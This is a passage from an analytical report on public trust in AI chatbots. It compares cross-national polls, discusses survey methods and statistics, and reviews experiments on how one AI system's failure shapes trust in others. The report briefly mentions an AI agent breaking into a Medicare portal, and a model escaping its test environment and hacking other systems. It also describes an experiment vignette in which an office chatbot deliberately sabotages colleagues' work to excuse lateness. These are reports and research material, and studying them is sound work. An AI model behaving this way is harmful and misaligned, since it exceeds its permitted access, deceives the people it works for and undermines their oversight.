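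Ipsos (2026), a commercial pollster, surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It surveyed about 1,000 people in most of the larger countries but only 500 in South Korea. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work", and with a statement that they trusted AI "to not discriminate or show bias towards any group of people".

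Ipsos also asked in its 2025 survey whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data about AI.

| Country | Mainly concerned (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | Nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | Trust AI to be unbiased (Ipsos, 2026) | Trust AI tools without checking (Ipsos, 2026) | Trust own country to regulate (Poushter and colleagues, 2025) | Trust own government to regulate (Stanford HAI, 2025 data) |
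|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 64% | 41% | 23% | 44% | 31% |
| India | 19% | 63% | 80% | 63% | 89% | 65% |
| Japan | 28% | 31% | 42% | 24% | 41% | 32% |
| South Korea | 16% | 40% | 52% | 27% | 55% | 46% |
| China | not polled | 40% | 80% | 52% | not polled | no figure |
| Britain | 39% | 62% | 38% | 20% | 57% | 39% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 47% | 42% |
| Germany | 29% | 41% | 46% | 15% | 70% | 49% |
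| Italy | 50% | 45% | 60% | 34% | 37% | 50% |

The three kinds of answer often suggest different levels of trust within the same country. The Japanese are among the least nervous people in the Ipsos survey, but fewer than half trust AI to be unbiased or their country to regulate it. Germans are fairly calm and trust their state to regulate AI, but they are among the least willing to leave an AI tool's work unchecked. Indians are nearly as nervous as Americans but about twice as likely to trust AI to be fair.

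#### How much of this is the questionnaire

India shows how much a survey's method can change the result. Only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned in the Pew survey, while 63% said they were nervous in the Ipsos one. Pew asked people whether they were more excited, more concerned, or equally both, and another 39% of Indians chose "equally". Adding the two Pew groups gives 58%, which is close to the Ipsos figure.

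Ipsos and Pew also surveyed different groups of Indians. Ipsos warns that its Indian and Chinese samples are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and describes them as the "connected" part of it. When Pew sent out interviewers in India, 35% of people said they had heard nothing at all about AI, and 26% gave no answer to the question about worry. People who have never heard of AI don't worry about it, but that isn't a sign that they trust it.

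The two American figures on regulation differ by 13 points, although Pew asked its question from 24 to 30 March 2025 and Ipsos from 21 March to 4 April. Because the dates overlap, events in the news cannot explain the gap, which must come from the wording, the answer options or the samples. The surveys also rank countries differently. Pew found that more people in Britain than in Italy trust their own country to regulate AI, while Ipsos found the reverse.

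Some of the trust recorded in the Ipsos survey may reflect a general willingness to agree with statements. In India, 67% agreed with "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway", and 63% agreed that they trust AI tools and therefore don't check them. At least 30% must have agreed with both, although the two are hard to reconcile. Ipsos also asked whether people trust other people not to discriminate. In India 81% did, compared with 38% in the United States and 28% in Japan. Much of the difference in the table may therefore have nothing to do with AI, since the gap between India and Japan is larger for trust in people than for trust in AI.

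Still, the differences between countries reflect more than who answers online surveys. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, according to a summary by Stanford HAI. Employees in India and China reported high trust in AI at work, while trust in most North American and European countries was between 40% and 48%. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for age and education.

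### Why low trust and alarming news prove little

In Sanguinetti and Palomo's study of headlines, British and American papers had the highest anxiety scores, and one German, one French and one Spanish paper had the lowest. In the Ipsos survey, 64% of Americans and 62% of Britons are nervous about AI, against 52% of Spaniards, 49% of French people and 41% of Germans. The two rankings are similar, and someone could use them to argue that the press makes people afraid of AI.

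The fit gets worse with other questions. On Pew's measure of worry, Britain and Spain are both at 39%, and France is at 35%. Only 26% of the French, who read comparatively calm headlines, trust their personal data to companies that use AI, the lowest share among the 32 nationalities in the Ipsos survey. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland also score between 63% and 67% for nervousness, so the English word "nervous" may be easier to agree with than its translations. Editors may also print more alarming stories because their readers are already uneasy.

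Even a perfect match between headlines and opinion would leave several other explanations, because the countries differ in much more than their newspapers.

In an Ipsos survey, 83% of workers in India and 90% in China said AI tools had saved them time in the past year, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. People who benefit from a tool have a reason to trust it, but distrust can also lead people to use AI less.

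Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. A poll in a poor country therefore includes many people with little to base an opinion on. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This fits poorly with the idea that more news makes people more afraid, although people who like technology also seek out news about it.

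In China, 77% of respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy within three to five years, as did 65% in India, 24% in the United States and 18% in Britain. Ipsos found a strong correlation between this expectation and excitement about AI. People who expect to gain from AI may forgive many of a chatbot's mistakes.

In most of the countries Pew polled, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. People also seem to judge foreign regulators by their opinion of the country rather than by its AI laws. Among Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

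A researcher could try to control for all four statistically, but 25 or 32 countries is a small sample, and the four are correlated with one another. It is easier to learn something by comparing one country at two points in time.

### Carma's comparison of media tone and public mood

Carma tried to compare press coverage with public opinion directly, through an analysis of 12,000 articles and a survey of 6,300 people in 19 markets. The company sells media monitoring, so it benefits commercially when clients believe that the two have diverged. According to Middle East AI News, Carma concluded that the media in most of those markets overstated the public's excitement about AI. The public feared cybercrime, fraud, deepfakes and election interference far more than the coverage suggested.

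If that is right, the public's views were more fearful than the tone of newspaper coverage, contrary to the usual complaint about frightening news. The finding is plausible because a survey respondent may have had a scam call that morning, whereas a business reporter writes about product launches.

The exact gaps are much less certain. In Saudi Arabia, Carma put public excitement 14 points above the excitement in the country's media, and public trust 10 points below the trust that the media portrayed. These gaps compare a percentage of people with a percentage of articles, and there is no obvious reason to treat 60% of one as equivalent to 60% of the other. If Carma spread its respondents evenly across markets, it had about 330 in each, so the survey figures alone have a margin of error of more than five points.

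Carma's labels also conflict with other polls. Carma calls Japan an "AI-anxious" market, with high fear and low excitement, while Ipsos found that only Israelis were less nervous about AI than the Japanese. Both pollsters may have measured something real, but comparing countries' newspaper coverage with their public mood is not much use if the result depends on which poll is used.

### Before and after in the United States

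Pew has asked Americans nearly the same question about excitement and concern over AI since 2021, so the answers can be compared with the incidents. The dates and results in the table come from Pew Research Center (2026). The last column lists some of what happened between polls.

| Dates of the poll | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | The launch of ChatGPT two weeks earlier |
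| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | Bing's declaration of love, the death in Belgium, the Italian suspension of ChatGPT |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | Gemini's false historical pictures |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | Grok's praise of Hitler, the Raine lawsuit, Grok's sexual images |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, far more than chance would produce. Kevin Roose's column about his conversation with Bing appeared in that period, but so did Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, Sam Altman's testimony to Congress and the first months in which millions of people could try ChatGPT. With only two polls almost eight months apart, nobody can tell how much of the rise, if any, each one caused.

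Chatbot incidents were probably not the main cause of the rise in nervousness. Ipsos reports that nervousness is higher in every country than five years ago, and that almost all of the rise came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread. ChatGPT reached nearly every country, while the incidents of early 2023 got more attention in some countries than in others.

The national figure has barely changed since then, which is more surprising. Between June 2025 and June 2026, Americans read about teenagers' deaths, a killing, a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler and images of undressed children, yet the figure rose by only two points. Pew puts the margin of error at 1.6 points for the earlier poll and 1.8 for the later one, which makes about 2.4 for the difference between them, so the figure may not have changed. Ipsos found much the same, with 63% or 64% of Americans saying they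 were nervous in every year from 2023 to 2026.

The incidents may still have had an effect. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so somebody who has come to fear chatbots in particular may give the same answer as before. In 2023, 88% of Americans were already at least as concerned as they were excited, so few people were left who could join them. The June 2026 poll was also taken before the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare portal.

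#### The young and the unemployed

The average stayed steady even though younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of under-30s who are mainly concerned rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%, which partly offset the rise.

Worry about jobs may explain this better than the lawsuits do, even though the victims in the best-known cases were teenagers and young adults. In the same two years, the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it rose only from 69% to 72%. Failing to find a first job gives a student a more immediate reason to resent AI than reading about a chatbot's conversations with a stranger. Pew didn't ask which of the two had changed people's minds,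 and for some respondents it may have been both.

#### Trust in the American government

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, about six weeks after the scandal over Grok's images. According to Good Morning America's report on the survey, 67% doubted their government would regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, that share had risen from 54% in 2024 to 74%.

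The change of administration in January 2025 is a simpler explanation for this than Washington's handling of Grok. Democrats who trusted Joe Biden's officials to regulate AI did not trust Donald Trump's. Americans trusted AI companies no more than they trusted the government. In a CNN poll published at the same time as Pew's, 69% trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

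Incidents could also have made AI seem more important without making people more worried, as agenda-setting theory would predict. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a poll by the British firm Public First in which just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI among their main concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. However, one poll cannot show a rise, and the poll's category, "AI development", covers unemployment and war as well as chatbots.

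### India in 2025 and South Korea in 2021

The timing of Ipsos's 2025 survey happens to allow a before-and-after comparison in India. The survey began on 21 March, in the week when Grok's abusive language in Hindi was national news. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India had risen by 14 points since the 2024 survey, the sharpest rise of any country.

Grok is a poor explanation for the rise. Much of the coverage was amused, and the share of Indians excited about AI also went up, by two points. The previous poll was from 2024, so a year of other news and experience separated the two. Expected job loss is again a plausible alternative explanation: in 2026, 58% of Indian respondents thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% of Americans. Ipsos's 2026 report doesn't give earlier figures for India alongside the new ones, so it doesn't show whether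 the rise lasted.

The international survey series began too late to compare South Korean opinion before and after the Lee Luda incident. Ipsos began its yearly survey in 2022, a year after Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot. In 2025, after years of news about investigations and a lawsuit, South Koreans were the least worried about AI of the 25 nationalities in Pew's survey. Whatever effect the incident had at the time, it did not leave them unusually afraid of AI in general.

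South Koreans are more suspicious about personal data, the subject of the Luda case. Only 36% trust companies that use AI to keep their data safe, compared with an average of 47% across 32 countries. The Luda case doesn't necessarily explain the low figure, since trust is even lower in Canada (27%) and France (26%), which had no part in the case.

### How large a poll would have to be

Even well-timed polls may be too small to detect the effect of an incident. Suppose a chatbot scandal is front-page news in one country and barely mentioned in another. In each country, pollsters ask 1,000 people whether they trust AI before the scandal and a different 1,000 after it.

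| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide coverage | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Little coverage | 60% | 59% | −1 point |

The change in the country with little coverage serves as an estimate of how trust would have changed without the news. Trust fell by one point there and by five points in the other country, so the estimated effect of the coverage is −5 − (−1) = −4 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

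Each of the four polls has its own sampling error, and the errors add up. For a poll of *n* people in which a share *p* say yes, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The 95% margin for the four-point effect is therefore

1.96 × √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 1,000] ≈ 0.061,

or about six points. The true effect could be a fall of ten points or a rise of two. The polls are consistent with serious damage to trust and with none.

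A newspaper in the first country would probably make a more definite claim, such as "Trust in AI falls after scandal." That headline would be true, because the fall from 60% to 55%, taken alone, is larger than its margin of error of about 4.3 points and so is statistically significant. But the fall wouldn't show that the scandal caused it.

Pollsters would need nearly 5,000 people in each of the four polls to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect. Ipsos questions 500 in South Korea. Polling the same people each time would help, because differences between the polls would not then come from a different mix of respondents. But the method's main assumption is that trust would have changed equally in both countries without the scandal, and a larger sample would not make that true. If the first country also had a wave of layoffs that month, pollsters would wrongly attribute any effect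 of the layoffs on trust to the chatbot scandal.

### What people learn from their own use

News is only one way to find out that chatbots fail. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults online for the University of Wisconsin–Madison between 7 and 16 October 2025. They describe the sample as nationally representative. They asked about hallucinations, false answers that an AI system makes up.

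More of these Americans agreed that they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real (53.3%) than that they had heard people say AI can "hallucinate" or make things up (46.6%). Most (74.4%) knew that an answer might be wrong even when AI gives it with certainty, and only 14.9% thought that AI makes things up only when somebody uses it in a bad way.

Trust in generative AI, which produces text and images, depended heavily on what the researchers asked about. Almost half of respondents (48.8%) agreed that it can produce reliable content. Fewer agreed that its designers had the public's best interest in mind (28.9%), that it can tell true from false (25.6%), or that it can make the right decisions without supervision (22.3%).

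About 65% also agreed that generative AI systems should be "held responsible" for the consequences of their decisions. No court can make a chatbot pay damages, so some respondents may have meant the company. The headlines that describe Grok apologising and ChatGPT confessing also treat chatbots as responsible, but one survey cannot show that people got the idea from them.

Eom and colleagues report one direct, unexpected link between news and attitudes. People who paid attention to the media, especially to stories about the politics and ethics of new technologies, were more likely to support industry funding for AI research, at 60.3% against 52.1% overall. The researchers write that attention to media "increased" support, but their survey can't establish that, because graduates also supported such funding more (60.7%) and may well follow this kind of news more closely.

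Most incidents since 2024 involved something rarer than a wrong answer. The Next Web (2026) reported that in Pew's February 2026 survey, one in ten Americans used chatbots for emotional support and about half used no chatbot at all. Few people can compare a story about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager with their own experience. News could therefore affect trust more through those stories than through stories about hallucinations, although these polls do not test this.

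Regular users seem to keep trusting chatbots even after errors. For *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026), a study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025. Interviewees in both countries generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media, apart from the outlets they had chosen themselves. When a chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they forgave the error and tried again. Many of the Indian interviewees regarded chatbots as neutral aggregators with little bias, although their government had accused Gemini of bias a year and a half earlier.

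People with those views may dismiss a report about a dangerous chatbot as another example of media bias. But 53 interviews can't show how common those views are, and the researchers recruited only people who used a chatbot at least once a week and followed the news. No interviewee described wrong answers as a reason to stop using chatbots, but anyone who had stopped for that reason would not have qualified for an interview.

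## What experiments show about one chatbot's failure and trust in the rest

Polls can't easily show whether a story about one chatbot changes what people think of the others, because people who read the story may already differ from those who didn't. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to read different texts, so each group has about the same mix of optimists and worriers.

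Error generalisation means thinking less of other AI systems because one failed. An experiment can test for it by comparing people who read about a failure with people who read about an AI system that behaved normally. If the comparison group instead reads about a human who made the same mistake, the experiment shows only whether people generalise more from machines than from humans.

### A miscalculation in Michigan

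The largest set of experiments, reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), used the human comparison. It included 13 studies with 3,724 people. The researchers preregistered all 13, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The failures were mistakes in public services, such as paying benefits, and involved no chatbots.

One of the studies had 502 participants, whom the researchers recruited online.

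1. Everyone read that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations in the United States are inaccurate.
2. A random half read that Michigan had used an algorithm for these calculations and that a state review had found most of them wrong. The other half read the same text with "a person" in place of "an algorithm".
3. Participants rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, working for Arkansas was to make wrong calculations. The scale ran from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

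The average rating was 5.44 for the second algorithm and 4.77 for the second person. To judge the size of that gap, researchers divide it by the typical spread of the answers, using the standard deviations of the two groups (1.18 and 1.25):

(5.44 − 4.77) / √[(1.18² + 1.25²) / 2] ≈ 0.55

Assuming the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who had read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 65% of the time. The difference is clear, but the two groups' ratings overlapped considerably.

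The studies have a serious gap because no group read about an algorithm that had worked. Participants might have given the Arkansas algorithm 5.44 even without hearing about Michigan, because they expected algorithms to be bad at this job. The error rate in step 1 was meant to give both groups the same starting point, but it did not distinguish between algorithms and people.

The gap between algorithms and people was fairly consistent. It was about half a point when Longoni and colleagues adapted real news articles, including one about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. It was similar in a nationally representative American sample and among people who had trained or worked in computing. In the Michigan study, participants who did well on a 16-question quiz about AI generalised as much as those who did badly.

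Two changes to the text removed the gap between ratings of algorithms and people. In one study, some participants also read that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms "share very few similarities". They gave the second algorithm 4.64 and the second person 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants without the extra text gave 5.28 and 4.39. However, the extra text almost gave participants the answer. In another study, participants rated an algorithm that only assisted a human official, who made the final decision. The average fell to 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone, but some participants may have been rating the official.

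The most relevant result for chatbot news comes from a smaller study of 299 people, which added a company brand to the comparison. After a scandal, participants gave a second algorithm 5.14, a second person 4.46 and a second brand 4.21. If chatbots work the same way, a headline saying that ChatGPT coached a teenager towards suicide could damage trust in rival chatbots more than one that blames OpenAI. The critic Parker Molloy argued that anthropomorphic headlines protect companies, but they might also spread the damage to competitors. The researchers did not test headlines, so this is a guess.

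### An assistant that sabotaged the office

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the comparison missing from the benefit studies. In its first experiment, about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for late work, and the download disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, were in general to behave immorally.

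In the second experiment, with 684 Americans, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

| Group judged | After the ordinary download | After the sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

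These experiments show that just reading about one AI system's bad behaviour can make people think worse of other AI systems. The reading also made participants less willing to say that AIs deserve moral concern, such as respectful treatment. In the second experiment, their rating of how much moral concern AIs deserve fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while the small fall in the rating for humans was not statistically significant.

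The evidence for the "double standard" in the title is less clear. Participants generalised from Ezal to all AIs but not to all humans, yet even after the sabotage they thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally. They had also known hundreds of humans, so one more bad one gave them little new information. When the human group was narrower, as in the first experiment, people generalised from humans too. The rise was still larger for chatbots, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), which is weak evidence that people treat chatbot and human assistants alike.

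Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements and did not ask participants whether they would rely on an AI system. A person may think AIs are capable of sabotage and still use one to summarise a report.

### Are AI systems all alike, or unable to learn?

Longoni and colleagues think that people generalise because they see AI systems as a uniform group. In the Michigan study, participants rated how similar either such algorithms or such people are to one another, and the average was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in the main ratings. But participants answered the similarity questions after predicting the second failure, so some may have called the algorithms alike to justify their prediction. The study with the extra text about different contractors is better evidence, because the researchers changed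 participants' belief about similarity and the predictions changed too.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In each of their four experiments, which used different settings, people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. The idea fits attribution theory, an account of how people explain events. According to *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, the theory holds that people who blame a failure on a stable cause expect it to happen again. Someone who believes AI can't learn would therefore expect it to repeat an error, but might blame an official's error on tiredness and expect better the next day.

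But that explains only why people would expect the same program to fail again. To conclude that a different program will also fail, they must believe that the two share the fault, so the second explanation seems to depend on the first. The contractor study also weakens the second explanation, because participants stopped treating algorithms differently from people although they had read nothing about algorithms being able to learn. They had read that the algorithms differed in their "capabilities", though, and some may have taken that to include learning.

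Longoni and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for the first sabotage experiment, in which people generalised equally, or nearly so, from human and chatbot assistants. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this is because personal assistants also seem alike. But officials who calculate unemployment benefits are just as narrow a group, and people generalised from them less than from algorithms. Manoli and colleagues did not measure perceived similarity, so their explanation remains untested.

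*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) offers a third proposal, based on "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. One bad experience might lower that confidence and so put people off unrelated algorithms, even if they know the algorithms are different.

Researchers could separate the first two causes by telling participants either that two chatbots are similar or that they are different, and either that the failed one learns from errors or that it does not. If perceived similarity is the cause, a competitor should explain how its chatbot differs from the one that failed. If the cause is a belief that AI can't learn, showing that developers have corrected past failures would help more.

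### Reading about AI and talking to a chatbot

Many people who read about a chatbot's failure also use one. Two German experiments from August 2025 suggest, but do not prove, that news has less influence on people who have just talked to a chatbot. In the first, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger gave 862 people an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 2026). One version emphasised progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted the AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale.

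In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that again emphasised either progress or risk. They then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces and rated it. This time the progress version raised trust by only 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. The risk version made people more afraid, and more fearful participants trusted the chatbot slightly less.

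The two experiments differed in too many ways to establish that a few minutes of conversation outweighed the article. The articles had different subjects. Participants in the first experiment rated the AI they had read about, while those in the second rated a chatbot that the article never mentioned. The gap between 0.43 and 0.11 also falls just short of statistical significance, according to a rough calculation from the published margins.

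The 0.43 figure applies only to articles that didn't describe the chatbot as either warm and empathetic or precise and objective. Silva Luna and colleagues also tested articles with each of these descriptions, and their other coefficients imply almost no difference between the progress and risk versions of those articles. Journalists often describe a chatbot's character, so the effect of framing on ordinary readers could be smaller than 0.43.

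Other researchers have tested what people learn from using AI themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people a diagram-drawing program that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors relied on it less. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Both good and bad experiences carried over from one task to the next. When participants' estimate of the system's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher.

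To better test whether using a chatbot affects trust more than news about it does, researchers could randomly assign both. Some participants would read about a chatbot's failure and others about something else. Half of each group would then use that chatbot for a week.

### How well the results apply to chatbot news

Longoni and colleagues published their results in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch. Their participants judged unnamed government systems that few had ever used. People now know several chatbots by name, and some can probably tell Grok's manner from ChatGPT's. If people generalise errors because AI systems seem similar to them, familiarity with different chatbots should make them generalise less. Longoni and colleagues expect the effect to extend to customer service chatbots, and Wang and Laufer argue that a crisis over one organisation's generative AI can damage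 other organisations in the same sector. Neither claim is a measurement of how people react to a real chatbot scandal.

The stories were also partly or wholly invented. Even the studies based on real articles needed a false version in which a person had made the algorithm's mistake. The stories in the sabotage experiments stated as fact that a chatbot had acted deliberately to have an excuse. Real documents seldom support such a claim, so those experiments may tell us more about the effects of sensational reporting than those of accurate reporting. Participants also had to read attentively. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of their recruits, mostly for failing to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human. Many people who scroll past a headline would presumably fail that check too.

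The American samples are another limitation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), researchers found that a humanlike chatbot affected trust differently in different parts of the world. They measured trust partly by letting participants risk points worth real money on whether the AI would return some of them. How far people generalise one AI's error to others may also vary by country. Dai and colleagues work in Shanghai, but they used the online panel Prolific, from which Manoli and colleagues drew their Americans, so the university's location is weak evidence of where the participants came from. Chen, Luo and Yin, who work in Macau and Jiangxi, tested how an AI doctor could regain the trust of 512 people after its own failure, which doesn't show what those people thought of other AI doctors. Repeating the American experiments would be especially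 useful in India, where people reported far more trust in AI, and in South Korea or Japan.

Most participants answered within minutes of reading, so their answers can't show how long an effect lasts. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that five confidently wrong answers caused a lasting drop in trust, but it measured this over later questions in the same task, not over months. *Safety Nudges* (2026) followed chatbot users for two weeks and showed them prompts about risks. Participants became more doubtful that answers were correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change correspondingly. The prompts appeared while people were using a chatbot, so the effect of a single news story might fade faster.

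### When it is reasonable to distrust the other chatbots

*Algorithmic Transference* claims in its subtitle that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. Its experiments show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a human's, but not that they generalise too much. Longoni and colleagues argue that government agencies buy or build their systems separately, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. But separate contractors can use the same methods and data. People may also generalise too little from human errors, since two officials could have had the same poor training.

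How far a failure should lower trust in other chatbots depends on whether they are likely to share the fault. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots in general handle conversations about suicide badly. She then reads that one of them did. She would have expected such a story with a probability of 90% if the fault is general, and 30% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the new probability is

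(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.43.

Her estimate that all chatbots share the fault should therefore roughly double. If the article adds that only this company had switched off a safeguard, the failure was about equally likely whether or not the fault is general, so her estimate should stay near 20%.

On this reasoning, people can infer little about other chatbots from the praise of Hitler that xAI blamed on its own code change, or from Scatter Lab's use of private messages to train Lee Luda. But people who think that AI systems are all alike are partly right, because all language models sometimes make things up, and chatbots built on the same underlying model can inherit its faults. A blog post, *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33%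 by chance, and the best models were the most alike in their errors. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes research on people whom every commercial model in a market misclassifies.

People don't necessarily overreact to errors they see for themselves, either. Biswas and colleagues found that participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule would. However, these participants saw a steady series of right and wrong answers, while news readers mostly hear about failures and may not realise how many conversations went well.

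Trust may also have been too high to begin with. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, say that people see language models write poems and answer complex questions, and wrongly assume that they won't fail at basic tasks. A story about a failure may correct that assumption.

A sound correction in trust is also limited to similar uses. A parent who reads about a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager has good reason to stop a child from confiding in any chatbot that hasn't been shown to handle such conversations safely, but little reason to stop using one to check grammar. Excessive distrust can also do harm. In one of Longoni and colleagues' studies, people who had read about a faulty algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits even if they needed them.

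With chatbots, checking the answers is often an easier response. One participant in *Safety Nudges* still trusted chatbots but was "more aware of when something may require a second look".

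## Does alarming coverage help or distort support for safety regulation?

People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about whether frightening news helps bring those rules about. Some think a vivid story about one victim can move politicians who have ignored years of expert reports. Others think such stories lead to bad rules or none.

### The argument that alarm helps

The argument has five steps.

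1. Politicians neglect the dangers of AI because few voters rank them among their main worries.
2. A vivid story about a real incident gets people's attention.
3. People who read it come to think that AI is more dangerous.
4. People who think AI is dangerous want stricter rules.
5. Politicians respond with rules that reduce the danger.

*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, defends a version of this. It argues that people would care about the danger of AI if they understood it, so smaller incidents can be enough to make governments act, despite the common belief that only a catastrophe will. Its example is the 2026 Hugging Face incident, named after an AI company, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked other systems.

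In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) turn the argument into advice for campaigners. They work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which both want stronger AI policy, and for the agency Blue State. They say they want to create "policy demand". In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This ranking supports the argument's first step, although the Public First poll, which asked about the next five years, put AI ahead of immigration.

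### The arguments that it distorts

The best-known objection to alarming coverage is that stories about extinction draw attention away from discrimination, misinformation and other present harms. It assumes that such stories make people worry about extinction, and that people and governments can attend to only so many dangers. The editors of the journal Nature hold this view. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their 2023 editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

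Coverage could also misdirect regulation if reporters pick the most dramatic culprit, readers accept it, and lawmakers write a rule against it while the original fault remains. One reason to take this risk seriously comes from *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on how to explain social issues. The institute found that Americans tend to see technology as neutral and blame any harm on individual "bad actors", so they underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

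Repeated alarming coverage may also weaken support for regulation, because each shocking story surprises people less, they come to see the behaviour as normal, and public pressure fades before anyone writes a rule. A reader's comment on the essay *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* gives the example of Bing's chatbot, Sydney, whose threats people set to music and shared jokes about. The essay itself argues that a disaster serves as a warning only if people already understand what it means.

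Finally, an exaggerated alarm may discredit a true one. Trippenbach and colleagues favour vivid stories, but they worry that films about killer robots have taught audiences to put AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. Anyone who remembered the false reports in 2017 of runaway Facebook bots had a similar reason to dismiss the true reports of agents breaking out in 2026. None of the experiments below tests whether people reason this way.

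### Frightening texts and support for rules

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment in which 1,936 Americans read a short definition of AI. A randomly chosen quarter read only this definition. The others also read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see either no pictures or pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly-looking household robots, or murderous machines from the Terminator and Avengers films.

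On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. Neither figure differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence. The pictures had no effect on their own, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence was paired with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening one was paired with pictures of the film villains. That gap looks large partly because it compares the two most extreme of 16 combinations, each with only about 120 people.

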